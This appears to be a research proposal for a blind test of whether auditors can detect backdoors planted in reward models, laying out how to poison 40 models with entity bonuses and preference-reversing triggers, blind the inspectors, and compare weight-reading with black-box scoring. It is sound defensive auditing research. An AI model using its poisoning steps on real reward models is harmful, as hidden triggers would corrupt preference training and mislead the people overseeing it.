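A short search in October 2026 found no blind test on reward models. In one of the three nearest studies, Hahm and colleagues planted a bias in a reward model, but they knew the keyword when they tested for it. *RewardExplainer* looked for biases without a list of suspects, but nobody had planted them, so there was no way to count what it missed. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes an auditor that reads a reward model's hidden states, but it does so to flag responses that exploit the model.

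The smallest experiment that would give a useful detection rate needs about 40 reward models. The design below is a proposal.

1. Train 40 small reward models from the same base, each on a different random part of one preference dataset. Give ten of them a bonus for a named entity and another ten a trigger that reverses preferences. Draw the names and triggers at random from long lists, and use 1% poison in half of each group and 5% in the other half.
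2. Add the same number of extra pairs to the 20 clean models, containing other names and odd strings but with honest labels. Otherwise, the inspectors could succeed by detecting that a model had seen unusual text.
3. Check that each implant changes the rewards or margins as intended, and replace any that don't work before the inspection starts.
4. Remove file names and training logs that could give away the answers, shuffle the models, and don't tell the inspectors how many are planted.
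5. Give two teams the same trusted preference pairs, the same clean reference model and the same amount of time. The first team may read the weights of models 1 to 20 but may only score texts with models 21 to 40. The second team does the reverse.
6. For each model, collect a verdict, one named implant and, where the team could read the weights, a ranked list of features. Then release the preference data and let the teams revise their answers, to measure what the data adds.

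Swapping the teams halfway gives every model one inspection with the weights and one without, so a difference in skill between the teams doesn't favour either method. The comparison then depends on the implants that only one method found. If there are five of these and reading the weights found them all, the chance of that result with equally good methods is 1 in 32, or about 3%.

Some of the materials already exist. The competition's clean reward model could be the control that Liu and colleagues' SUDO experiment lacked. The inspectors could practise and set their cut-offs on checkpoints that Christian and colleagues have published from their controlled reward-model training. They could also practise on the SPY Lab's poisoned reward models, but those are not suitable for the blind test because the competition's triggers are public.

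Training autoencoders would probably take the most compute. Korznikov and colleagues needed 12 hours per dictionary, and at that rate, covering one layer of each of the 40 models would take 480 hours on an A100 GPU. The inspectors could reduce this time by scoring texts first and training autoencoders only for the models that look suspicious, but they would then miss any implant that the scores don't reveal.

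Testing forty models would give an overall detection rate but only rough comparisons between groups of implants. Finding all ten triggers would support a detection rate of at least 74% for triggers, and finding all five implants at 1% poison would support a rate of at least 55% for that group. Finding none of the 20 implants would show with 95% confidence that the method detects at most 14% of implants like these.
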